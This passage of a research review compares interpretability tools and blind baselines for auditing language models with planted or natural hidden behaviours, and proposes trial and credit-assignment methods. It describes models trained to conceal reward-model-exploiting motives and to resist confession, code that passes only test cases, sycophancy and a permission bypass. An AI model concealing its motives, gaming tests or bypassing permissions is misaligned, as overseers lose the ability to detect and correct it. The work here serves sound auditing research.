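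With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool was text completion, a black-box tool that removes the chat format and lets the tested model continue raw text. The model may then write things it has learned to hide as an assistant. Text completion made almost no difference when the agent had to think of the openings itself, but the success rate rose to 58.0 percent when a second model wrote a varied set of openings and collected the results. The next two best tools also used this kind of help, which the researchers call scaffolding. One has the tested model write the user's next message (53.2 percent), and the other writes part of the tested model's reply for it (51.6 percent).

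The five white-box tools were an SAE, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering vector and the logit lens, which reads an activation from the middle of a model as if the model were about to produce its next word. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
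|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The tools included in these averages performed very differently. A steering vector meant to make the model honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent overall. On the models in the first row, it did 11 points worse than chat alone, which scored 40.2 percent, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 percent on the same models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. On the models in the last row, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

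SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, but they helped in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about regulation whenever a user mentions a specific AI law. On one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until it found the bias. Defenders of SAEs describe this kind of contribution. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. The model was also one of twelve that the researchers had used while developing the tools.

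### Leads that agents failed to use

The researchers developed their tools using quick checks of whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the agent, a problem *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap.

For example, one model responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good lead. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this behavior. In other cases they ignored the tool, never calling unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

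Some tools also distracted the agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Petri, an automated auditor that turns short instructions into long test conversations, had a more mixed effect. Agents with its transcripts recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using chat alone. But they recognised models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 using chat alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Overall, Petri lowered the success rate to 30.9 percent.

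The tools also had unequal opportunities to find the hidden behaviours. The SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens read activations only from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the scaffolded black-box tools generated new inputs and could use a hint from the agent. Some hidden behaviours appear only in particular contexts, which the 50 general prompts may not include. Petri ran 106 scenarios before the agent saw any of its transcripts. Zhong and colleagues argue that a fair test compares each white-box method with a black-box method given the same queries.

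Unequal budgets matter less to a laboratory that only wants to find flaws, as long as it knows what resources each tool needs. But they make it hard to explain why the white-box tools did worse. The activations may have been uninformative, or the tools may have read the wrong ones.

### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on one model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 built by earlier researchers. Its training included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model had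 learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original experiment.

Agents with an NLA could find the motive without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's text across the response, which described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the habits had in common, and did not help them find many more individual habits.

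The results with training data are more relevant to search. Some agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents. They often searched for "reward model", found the documents almost immediately, and got no benefit from an NLA. Agents that could search all the training data, including the later stages, did worse, even though they had the same documents. They mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed misalignment begins there. An NLA improved their results, perhaps by correcting their mistaken idea about where to look. If so, advice to search the pretraining data might have worked just as well.

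SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions. An earlier study with the same organism found that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may therefore have been mostly a search engine for incriminating text. To avoid this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the documents out of the training data for both their SAE and their NLA. The NLA still had some knowledge of the documents in its weights because it started as a copy of the organism. This isn't an unfair advantage, since an auditor of a real model could make such a copy too.

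The choice of layer is a more serious concern. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the motive. An auditor who didn't know the answer would not have known which layer to choose and might have needed to train several NLAs.

The researchers also changed the grader, which they had taken from the earlier study, because they found that it gave too little credit to reports that established the motive from the model's internals instead of its training data. They added a clause to credit such evidence, adjusted the rubric until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports, and then froze it and graded every run. This was reasonable, since a grader that credits only one kind of evidence can't compare two kinds fairly. But the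 researchers who judged the old grader too strict had also built the tool that benefited from the change. Scores under both rubrics would show how much the change affected the results.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If auditors have the model from before a suspicious round of training, they can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 model organisms and their original models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

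$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

The researchers then translated this average difference into words and used it as a steering vector. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to offer a cosy cat coffee.

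An agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could ask both models up to five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms, and for 82 percent when it could ask no questions. An agent without the results, which could ask fifty questions, did so for 39 percent. The first agent also earned high marks for detail on 30 percent of the organisms, compared with 1 percent for the second. This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, and it came in an open-ended search.

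The benefit seems to come largely from how people make model organisms. Every training example shared a theme, such as cake baking, so the model could do better in training by always favoring that theme, even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during training, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 in any setting. They also found that the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot leaves little or no trace of this kind.

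Auditors can also compare two models by their answers alone. In 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested SAE-based methods and plain language models on this task and found the language models competitive (*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*). In Nick and Lily's earlier test, the SAE had done better than the language model. Improving the baseline can close such a gap, so a single comparison is not strong evidence for either method.

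### When a model will simply tell you

A few of Minder and colleagues' model organisms had learned to hide a secret word and give clues to it. Agents that could only ask questions did very well on these because the models' answers openly showed that they were playing a guessing game. Crediting a white-box tool with that discovery would be the error that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder.

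*AuditBench* reduces the problem by training its models not to confess. *Pando* controls it more directly. One-third of its 720 models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, one-third learned no explanation, and one-third learned to give a false rule that uses none of the facts in the real one. GPT-5.1 guessed the rule from the ten decisions and usually one other source of information, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to new cases. The question is specific because the evaluator is told that a rule exists and which ten facts it might use.

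The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each method predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
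| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking a model to explain its decisions is the best method if it answers truthfully. When it gives no explanation or a false one, the best method is relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient attribution that mathematicians used on knots. It estimates how much each fact pushes the model towards "yes" or "no". Relevance patching adds 4 or 5 points when evaluators see ten decisions and about 10 when they see only three, so it helps more when evidence is scarce. It also helps evaluators name the facts that matter. When the model gave no explanation, those with relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100 on this, compared with 61.6 for those who saw only the decisions.

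Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that has no access to the model's internals or its explanations. It generates rules of the right general form, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1 percent for models without explanations and 78.5 percent for models with false ones, nearly matching relevance patching in the second case. The program was given the general form of the rules, which nobody auditing a real model would know. Still, its success shows how much a good guess about the form of an answer can help.

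The other white-box tools failed because their scores mostly reflected what the model was reading and very little of how it decided, a problem that probably extends beyond Pando. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the importance scores from relevance patching, but less than 3 percent for the logit lens and the SAE methods. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching. It tested 78 variants and raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

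### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour. For example, when explaining code that contained a function `randomNum(max, min)`, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

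The researchers turned these experiments into a test. A predictor reads a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as true if it changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. This is a specified question, because the predictor is given the hypothesis. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

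| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them clearly hurt Gemini. Making more tool calls or reading more positions in the text didn't change this. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. The result was the same with a second target model. These failures are hard to attribute to a weak investigator, though that might explain the ones in *AuditBench*. The researchers also had no obvious motive to find them, since Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and two of the other three had been lead authors of the NLA paper.

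The predictors paid attention to the tools, but the tools misled them about as often as they helped. In one conversation about the streaming service Twitch, Gemma called a function with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different function. The NLA's text at that point was about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly expected Gemma to choose "xqc" even after someone changed the default. Without the NLA, the predictor noticed the default and answered correctly.

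As in Pando, the tools described the situation better than the cause. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the researchers found an explicit statement of the cause in the NLA's text for only three. The text often contained vaguer clues, but these added almost nothing to the information the predictor already had from the conversation. The NLA also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour.

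The researchers don't conclude that the tools are useless. Anyone who can run the model could find the answers in their test by making the edit, and a complete investigation costs about two dollars. Interpretability tools are needed for questions that this method can't settle, such as whether a model internally represents its situation as a likely test without revealing this in its output. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, and a model may represent more sophisticated behaviour more clearly. The test covers only tools that read activations, and the cause of a behaviour may be visible only in the weights or in the connections between layers. It excludes steering because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment.

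These are good reasons not to extend the result too far, but Karvonen and colleagues also think it is discouraging for the harder cases. Anthropic has claimed in its system cards, for example, that a model considered its bypass of a permission legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it not thought so, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They also pointed out in August 2026 that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have learned by reading the transcript alone. Without that comparison, readers generally can't tell how much the tool added.

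### Guessing the cause of the Russian replies

Karvonen and colleagues also ran something close to the missing blind baseline for the Russian replies. They described the behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for five hypotheses. Neither model could have learned the answer from the NLA paper, because their training data ended before it came out. Each model tried ten times, and a third model checked whether any hypothesis matched the cause the NLA had led to, which was mismatched training data. Opus 4.1 put this cause first in nine attempts and among its first three in all ten. Opus 4.5 put it first in three attempts and among its first three in six.

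The same test on other cases from the paper gave similar results. For the sum that Opus 4.6 misreported, both models' first hypothesis was always that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer itself. For the problem where Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, both models always included the memorised label among their first three hypotheses.

This is the best available evidence about how hard it was to think of the cause of the Russian replies, and it supports the view that a simple method would have worked. Anthropic could have asked Opus 4.5 the same question when the problem appeared.

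The people who wrote the description tried to leave out the cause, but they knew it, and that could have affected what they mentioned. The gap between nine first guesses and three is also large for two closely related models, so the result may depend a lot on details. A list of five hypotheses doesn't show which one is right, whereas the NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for this fault before others. This advantage mattered little if they could check all five quickly.

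The NLA deserves as much acknowledgement for the discovery as it did when the paper came out in May 2026, but the case is now weaker evidence for investing in NLAs.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could guess the approximate cause of almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. They haven't tested this, and a hundred hypotheses could take a long time to check. If they are right, auditors mainly need help telling good hypotheses from bad ones, and the tools failed at this in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may still help generate hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything odd.

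### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most favourable results come from planted flaws, so it matters whether these resemble natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still recovered the quirk much more easily from some models than from others. It was often hardest to recover when the researchers had added it during a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise.

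The researchers also made models that learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of another model that had it. The oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent in the models trained directly.

Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably make a quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons, the oracles did substantially worse in two, better in two and about the same in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding that even a small amount of unrelated text greatly weakened the traces. The difference may come partly from the tools. But in Minder and colleagues' experiment, mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well, and a weaker flaw should be harder to find with or without mixing. The later study matched the strength of the quirks, so it is the better test of mixing itself.

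Artificial flaws can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, checked 80 of Pando's models and found that training had damaged them. The models scored 85.7 percent as high as the original model on a test of conversation, and 46.7 percent as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers retrained these models by a different method, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but the damage may explain some of the tool's poor performance in Pando.

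Wang and colleagues then planted biases in a medical setting, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 models. All three white-box tools they tried, including an SAE, helped the agent find the racial bias. On a bias about patients' age, steering towards honesty made the agent do worse. The agent did best without these tools on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the bias, which is another instance of the elicitation confounder.

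In these experiments, SAEs seldom helped, and well-designed questioning of the model was hard to beat. Results for activation oracles and NLAs conflict across studies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites Karvonen and colleagues for the view that tools such as activation oracles give investigating agents no clear gains. This is too general, since agents with an oracle did better than agents with chat alone on 8 of *AuditBench*'s 14 behaviours. NLAs likewise helped to find the hidden motive but not to predict the effects of edits.

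A plausible explanation from Karvonen and colleagues is that a planted flaw often appears in a tool's output as something out of place, such as a secret word that occurs nowhere in the conversation. An agent can succeed just by looking for such oddities. In CHIVE, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so seeing it in a tool's output gave the agent no new information.

Nobody planted the fault behind the Russian replies, but the NLA's early references to Russian were the same kind of oddity. If the explanation is right, an NLA was well suited to that problem, even though a language model could have guessed the answer.

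## How to test and credit a tool that guides a search

About three months after the NLA paper published the cause of the Russian replies, Karvonen and colleagues asked language models to guess it. Anthropic's researchers could have spent a few minutes asking a model the same question before they opened the NLA. If they had saved its reply, they would have known from the start how much the tool added. A laboratory choosing between tools needs to run a trial that makes the same comparison across many problems.

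### Setting up the trial

Published work already includes some parts of such a trial. *AuditBench* runs one agent with and without each tool, and CHIVE compares each tool with a predictor that has read only the transcript. Other parts are proposals, borrowed mostly from medicine and drug discovery, such as sealing the baselines in advance, adding a sham tool and logging every lead.

Before anyone looks for an answer, the organisers write down what will count as a correct one and which simpler methods, or baselines, the tool has to beat. They save the exact prompts, software and budget for each baseline in a dated file that nobody can change later. Someone who expects a baseline to win should design it, because the result also depends on how skilfully people use each method.

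The problems should include both planted flaws, whose answers the organisers know, and natural ones, which are closer to what auditors face. CHIVE can supply natural problems involving a kind of behaviour that researchers choose, such as flattery or signs that a model suspects it is being tested. A filter removes prompt edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna. The test's wrong answers are hard to dismiss because each is a hypothesis that the investigating agent selected as promising enough to test. But CHIVE can find causes only in the prompt. To confirm a cause in the training data, as with the Russian replies, researchers would have to retrain the model, so a trial can include few problems of that kind.

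Tool developers need some problems to practise on, and those shouldn't count towards the result. *AuditBench* set aside twelve of its 56 models for this purpose but included them in its overall success rates.

An AI agent can repeat every problem under every condition, but people would remember the answers from earlier attempts. A fair design for human auditors, also a proposal, would have each one attempt a randomly chosen half of the problems with the tool and the other half without it, so that differences in skill cancel out on average.

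The two groups also need equal budgets. *AuditBench* limits how much its agent writes, but not how much computation the tools use. A better budget would count everything in money or hours, including a share of the tool's training and the time people spend reading its output.

Searchers must not know the answers beforehand, and agents should have no web access. But searchers will know whether they have a tool, and this may change where they look or how soon they give up. So another group should get a sham tool, whose output looks normal but comes from a different transcript or model. If searchers do as well with the sham as with the real tool, any benefit didn't come from the tool's readings of the model.

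Each searcher keeps a log of every lead, with its source, the time it took to check and whether it was right. At the end, the organisers remove any mention of the tool from the reports, so graders can't tell which group a report came from.

### Scoring the leads

The most direct measure is how much time or money a searcher spends before reaching the first correct lead. Failed searches make this harder to average. Suppose four auditors have eight hours each, and three succeed after two, three and five hours while the fourth never does. The three successes average 3.3 hours, but that average leaves out the failure. Counting the failure as the full eight hours gives an average of 4.5 hours, which is fairer as long as the success rate is reported with it.

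The logs also show what share of the leads were correct and how long the false ones took to rule out. If 5 of 20 leads are correct and each false one takes two hours to rule out, the auditor spends 30 hours on false leads, or six hours for each correct one.

Whether 5 out of 20 is a good result depends on how rare correct answers are. Drug researchers allow for this with the enrichment factor, which divides the success rate among a method's picks by the success rate among all candidates. If $h$ of $k$ leads are correct, and $H$ of all $N$ candidates are, then

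$$EF=\frac{h/k}{H/N}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations for a model's odd behaviours, and 10 of them are correct. A tool with 5 correct explanations among its 20 leads has an enrichment factor of

$$\frac{5/20}{10/1000}=\frac{0.25}{0.01}=25.$$

A list picked at random would do this well less than once in two million tries. The size of the enrichment is much less certain. With only 20 leads, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that are correct runs from about 9 to 49 percent, so the enrichment could be from about 9 to 49 times.

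The enrichment factor also has a maximum, which is 50 here because a list of 20 can't contain more than the 10 correct explanations. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, point out that a popular benchmark has about 61 wrong molecules for every right one, which limits scores to about that level. A useful method would need an enrichment of around 1,000, because it has to find as many drug candidates in a few hundred molecules as a laboratory finds in a few hundred thousand.

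They propose a version that follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$EF^B=\frac{\text{share of correct candidates that the method picks}}{\text{share of random candidates that it picks}}.$$

In the example this is $0.5/0.02$, which is again 25. To calculate it this way, researchers need only some answers they know to be correct and a random sample of candidates. They don't have to prove that the other 990 explanations are wrong, which would be hopeless for a large language model.

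Both versions compare a tool with random picking. If 4 of an engineer's own first 20 ideas are correct, the engineer's enrichment is 20, and the tool's is only a quarter higher. A trial should therefore report the baselines' enrichment next to the tool's.

### How easy tests misled drug researchers

In virtual screening, a program ranks a huge library of molecules by how well each should bind to a chosen protein, and chemists test only the top of the list in the laboratory. Real screens are slow and expensive, so developers usually test their programs retrospectively. They mix molecules that are known to bind with decoys that supposedly don't, and check whether the program ranks the binders first.

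Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, examined a widely used test of this kind, with 102 proteins, 22,886 binders and over a million decoys. They trained neural networks on the three-dimensional structure of each molecule in its protein, and the networks reached an average AUC of 0.98. When they replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and retrained the networks, the average was still 0.98. Without the protein, the networks could only use the molecules themselves to distinguish binders from decoys. They relied on similarities among binders of the same protein and on patterns left by the rule for choosing decoys.

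In an interpretability trial, the sham tool serves the same purpose as the dummy atom. Without a sham tool, researchers might credit an NLA for an agent's success when the agent succeeded because of the way people write planted flaws.

Chemists then built a replacement benchmark, LIT-PCBA, with molecules that laboratories had actually tested. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) found 2,491 non-binding molecules that appear in both its training and its test data. They also wrote a baseline that learns nothing and scores each molecule by its similarity to the closest binder in the training data. The baseline's median enrichment was 4.15, the same as that of two leading programs that use three-dimensional shape.

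Brocidiacono and colleagues tried to build a better test by using proteins unlike those in a standard training set. The docking program AutoDock Vina's median best enrichment fell from 32 on the older test, which used decoys, to about 3 on the new one. A simple nearest-neighbour method again beat every other program there. Some of the drop may be because the new test includes weaker binders, which are harder to find.

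Retrospective tests can also underrate a good method. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* describes a "false negative bias", which arises when some untested decoys really do bind. *AuditBench* may have a similar problem. Its researchers did not remove the quirks the original model already had, so an agent could lose marks for finding a real flaw that nobody had planted.

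Published successes on new problems are no more reliable as a guide. In *The Last Mile Problem*, Wang, Hentabli and colleagues (2026) note that published screens often report that more than 20 percent of the molecules tested bound. They consider this highly likely to be survivorship bias, because researchers almost never publish screens that fail. A series of public contests called CACHE avoids this bias by counting every entrant. Only 7 of 23 teams found any confirmed binder in the first contest, and only 5 of 25 did in the second. Success rates also depend on how success is defined. According to *Cache*, 73 molecules passed the first round of the first contest, with a median of two per team, so a typical team could have announced a success that later checks did not confirm.

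The third contest is a good model for interpretability. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 teams each chose up to 100 molecules that might bind to a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. The organisers had 1,739 made and tested them all. They began with a cheap test, repeated the promising cases with a different technique, and confirmed 28 molecules from nine teams. X-ray images of crystals later revealed three more that these tests had missed. The teams with confirmed molecules then submitted closely related molecules, which helped show whether a result was a fluke.

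The CACHE contest asked for new kinds of molecule, and most of the entries were new. But 27 of the 28 confirmed entries contained the same structure as binders that chemists had already published. The methods worked mainly where people already knew what an answer looked like. An interpretability trial should check for this by separately scoring the leads that resemble known flaws. A laboratory that has just diagnosed a fault in a model could also run a similar contest, in which it gives outside teams access to the model, keeps the diagnosis secret, and publishes every team's leads.

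### Dividing credit between tools

Auditors usually combine tools, so researchers running a trial also have to divide the credit among them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such cases in 1953. Each tool's credit is the average amount it raises the success rate when the tools are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose that searchers succeed 20 percent of the time with neither of two tools, 50 percent with A, 60 percent with B and 70 percent with both. If A comes first, it adds 30 points. If it comes after B, it adds 10. For B, the figures are 40 and 20. The Shapley values are therefore

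$$\phi_A=\frac{(50-20)+(70-60)}{2}=20,\qquad \phi_B=\frac{(60-20)+(70-50)}{2}=30.$$

Together they make up the whole rise from 20 to 70 percent. Under the rule, interchangeable tools get equal credit, and a tool that never helps gets none.

The result is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it can be a bad guide to spending, because tools that work together in opposite ways can have the same values.

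| | Tools that overlap | Tools that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither | 20% | 20% |
| With A only | 50% | 20% |
| With B only | 60% | 30% |
| With both | 70% | 70% |
| Shapley value of A | 20 points | 20 points |
| Shapley value of B | 30 points | 30 points |
| Loss from dropping A | 10 points | 40 points |

Adding A would help a laboratory that already has B only a little in the first case, but a great deal in the second. The second case is plausible in interpretability. For example, a tool that suggests leads might be useless without a quick way to check them.

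The division also leaves out the resources the tools require and the first 20 points, which searchers earn without either tool. It can't credit a tool that everybody uses. Most CACHE teams, including the winners, ran the same few docking programs, so comparing the teams can't show what those programs contributed.

Developers could also exploit the rule by entering the same tool twice. If B's developer enters an exact copy of it, the two overlapping tools above and the copy each get 16.7 points. The developer then gets 33.3 points in total, although the copy adds nothing. Organisers should therefore treat close variants as one tool.

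*AuditBench* tests its tools one at a time, so you can't calculate Shapley values from its results, because those require testing tools in combination. Testing all 4,096 combinations of twelve tools, at 896 runs each, would take almost 3.7 million runs. Three tools have only eight combinations, so a laboratory could feasibly test the few tools it might use together.

### A reporting form

A Shapley value averages over many searches, so it can't settle the credit for a single discovery. For that, readers need to know what happened in that particular search. In their post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations should separate what anyone can see in a transcript from what only the tool revealed. The proposed form below extends this idea to the lead, the evidence and later use. Its entries cover the Russian replies and come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues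 and from later tests.

| Question | The Russian replies |
|---|---|
| **The lead** | |
| Where did it come from? | NLA text that referred to Russian before the word "vodka" |
| What did the transcript show without the tool? | An English message that mentions vodka, and a Russian reply |
| What did blind baselines find? | None at the time. Later, two older models had the cause among their first three guesses in 10 and 6 of 10 attempts |
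| How many other leads failed, and at what cost? | Not reported |
| **The evidence** | |
| What supports the answer without the tool? | English prompts paired with foreign answers in the training data |
| What still depends on the tool? | The claim that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the first few words |
| What has nobody tested? | Whether the behaviour fades after retraining without those pairs |
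| **Later use** | |
| Where else has the tool helped? | A misreported sum, a planted hidden motive, and unspoken reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview |
| Where has it failed? | Predicting how edits to a prompt change behaviour |

With these entries, the NLA gets clear credit for the lead but only partial credit for the evidence. Results from later use are mixed, and they also depend on which version of the tool people use. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their scores for NLAs improved early in training, but some auditing scores got worse with longer training. Success with one NLA therefore doesn't guarantee success with another.

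The entry "not reported" may be the most useful on the form, since nobody can calculate the share of correct leads without that number.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for shared standards. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. They want a public place for negative and partial results, which papers usually leave out, and cite biology's reporting rules for experiments on gene activity as a precedent. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A laboratory could complete this form and still have chosen a weak baseline, so readers need the baseline's prompts and outputs as well as its score.

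### When a baseline should end investment

If a baseline later reproduces a discovery, the tool still deserves credit for it because the tool supplied the lead. The only exception is evidence that the account of the discovery was wrong, such as an email showing that an engineer had already found the answer.

Investment should end when the tool no longer adds enough to the best baseline to pay for itself. The baseline has to be blind, available at today's prices and successful on problems like those the laboratory expects next. Let $n$ be the number of searches a year, $V$ the value of an extra success and $C$ the yearly cost of the tool. Let $u$ be the upper end of the confidence interval for the tool's uplift, measured by comparing searchers who have both the baseline and the tool with searchers who have only the baseline. The proposed rule is to stop when

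$$n\,V\,u<C.$$

Suppose a laboratory runs 200 searches a year, values each extra success at \$5,000 and pays \$100,000 a year for a tool. If a large trial shows that the tool raises the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, it is worth no more than \$50,000 a year, and the laboratory should drop it. If a small trial can't rule out an increase of 15 points, the tool could be worth \$150,000 a year, so the laboratory should run a bigger trial, even if the best estimate of the increase is zero.

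The rule uses the upper end of the interval because a small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. The rule could keep a poor tool funded for years if nobody collects more data, so a funder should set a date for the next trial. A funder who expects a better version should also say how much better and by when.

A laboratory that stops investing in a tool can still keep it if it is already trained and cheap to run. The laboratory must also apply the rule separately to each of the tool's jobs. For example, the language models guessed well about the Russian replies, which weakens the case for using NLAs to find leads on such problems, but not the case for using them as evidence about a model's unspoken suspicions.

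### Cost, gaming and small numbers

Trials of this kind cost money that could go into better tools, but the amounts are modest when AI agents do the searching. *AuditBench* gives its agent 896 runs of 25,000 tokens with each tool. Karvonen and colleagues give the price of Claude Opus output as \$25 per million tokens, so the agent's own writing would cost \$560 per tool. Reading the tools' output and running the target model would add to this. For CHIVE, an investigation usually costs one or two dollars, and a cheaper open model produced successful ones for less than a tenth of that. Human auditors are much more expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for natural problems and for checking that tools that help agents also help people.

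Developers may also learn to win the trial without making a better tool. They can choose the measure after the trial. Huang and colleagues give the example of a drug-screening paper that reported only median enrichments, which were 1.46 and 1.80 for its two new programs and 1.31 for a simple comparison of molecular structures. When Huang and colleagues calculated the means from the same data, the simple method won by 2.49 to 2.18. Developers can also make a tool so cautious that it offers only obvious leads, a high share of which are correct. To prevent both, organisers should name the main measure in advance, publish the results for every problem and count how many correct leads the baselines had missed.

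The shortage of real discoveries is harder to deal with, because the result of a test can depend on a single success. *A prospective compound screening contest identified broader inhibitors for Sirtuin 1* reports that 4 of the 3,192 molecules in a contest strongly blocked the target protein, a rate of 0.13 percent, compared with 0.04 percent in an earlier laboratory screen. The difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With one fewer success, the p-value would have been about 0.13, and the difference would not have been significant.

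Interpretability has few real cases on which to test a tool. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 percent, a trial needs about 390 independent searches in each group. Detecting a rise from 50 to 80 percent takes about 40 in each group, so a small trial can reliably identify only very good tools.

Repeating the same problem helps less than it seems to. If $m$ runs on each problem tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ runs carry as much information as

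$$\frac{M}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *AuditBench* has 16 runs on each of its 56 models. If $\rho$ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 896 runs would be worth about 105. Organisers with a fixed budget should therefore buy more problems before more repetitions.

A sensible compromise is to use many planted flaws to estimate a tool's uplift and a few natural ones to check that some uplift remains. Laboratories could also pool their natural cases if they all used the same form to record their searches, including those that failed.

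### Baselines that have already read the answer

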